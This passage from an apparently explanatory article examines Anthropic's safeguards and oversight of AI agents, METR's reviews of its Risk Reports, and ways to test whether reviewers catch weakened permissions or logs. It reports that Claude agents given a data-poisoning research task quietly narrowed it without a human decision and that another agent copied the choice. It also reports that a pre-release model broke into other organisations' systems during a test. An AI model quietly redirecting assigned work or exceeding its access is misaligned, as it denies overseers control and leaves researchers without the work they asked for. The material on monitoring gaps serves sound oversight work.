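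Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. After setting aside exchanges by its own teams and deliberate tests, Anthropic read the remaining 62 by hand and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody has reported that an agent set the flag. But an infrastructure agent might copy a setting like this from one service to another, and this one removed both a safeguard and the means of noticing that it was gone.

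Both failures came from settings that may have been harmless at first. The old instructions became dangerous when an agent started other agents on a sensitive cluster, and the flag became dangerous when it applied to contractors. Change reviewers look at what is being edited, so they can easily miss an old, unedited setting that has begun to matter. A team has to check such settings regularly, especially before it gives agents access to a new system.

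The blog post suggests that the switch that turns off a safeguard shouldn't also be able to turn off its log, and that teams should regularly send a known bad input through each filter to check that it still reacts. This check is close to the invariant tests Anthropic already runs. A test that every stream of traffic reaches the filter could have exposed the gap within a day instead of eleven months.

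In a third case, researchers had a record of a change but did not read it at first. They had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave, so that they could study the problem. One agent was uncomfortable with this, so it decided to refine known methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote its decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents followed its example. The researchers were mostly watching automatic scores, which still looked normal. They discovered the change only after three days, when slow progress led somebody to open the notebook.

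Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the agent's reluctance, since the task could have been misused, but thinks it should have refused openly. The agents explained themselves in plain language and did not try to hide anything, but they still changed the direction of a piece of safety research without a person deciding on it.

In the longer term, Anthropic plans to collect the logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyze them. This would fill the gap in the record of the deleted jobs. AI would also do more of the reading, so somebody would still have to make sure that the agents being monitored can't change what the analysis covers.

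### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these practices comes from Anthropic, but some outsiders have seen more than the public. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report was nearly identical to the corresponding part of the February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's behavior, which the model might have recognized as tests.

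METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into other organizations' systems during a pre-release test in January, one of the four incidents above. This doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use, but it shows that a review based on what a company knows can miss things the company hasn't found yet.

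METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, though it did not conclude that the risk was high.

These reviews are real outside scrutiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for allowing it. They mainly test whether the company's arguments support its conclusions, rather than observing how engineers approve changes or checking how often they reject them.

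Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents. It found a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, because its original search had missed some runs with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier explanation, conceding that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. METR now has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission to hear confidential information from staff.

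Other checks are weaker. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some power over the company, can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports but did not request one in August. Anthropic did ask a Claude model to review the August draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also concluded that Anthropic could have published a version of one incident it had redacted entirely. The criticisms are useful, but an outsider can't tell what the model overlooked, and the model had an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged.

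Members of Congress have asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company did not fully answer. The question is central to premise 6. A complete public answer would help attackers, which is a good reason to answer privately, but then the public has to trust whoever receives the answer.

Other developers are even harder to judge. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may review infrastructure changes more strictly than Anthropic, or hardly at all. Anthropic's admissions therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it is worse than companies that have admitted less.

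No AI developer seems to publish how often its human reviewers reject an agent's infrastructure changes. A developer could publish that rate, and the share of such changes that no person reads, without helping an attacker. A low rejection rate can mean either that the agent's work is good or that the reviewers are inattentive, so the most informative addition would be results from a test in which the company secretly adds changes that weaken a permission or a log to the review queue. The company would report how many of these changes it added and how many its reviewers stopped.
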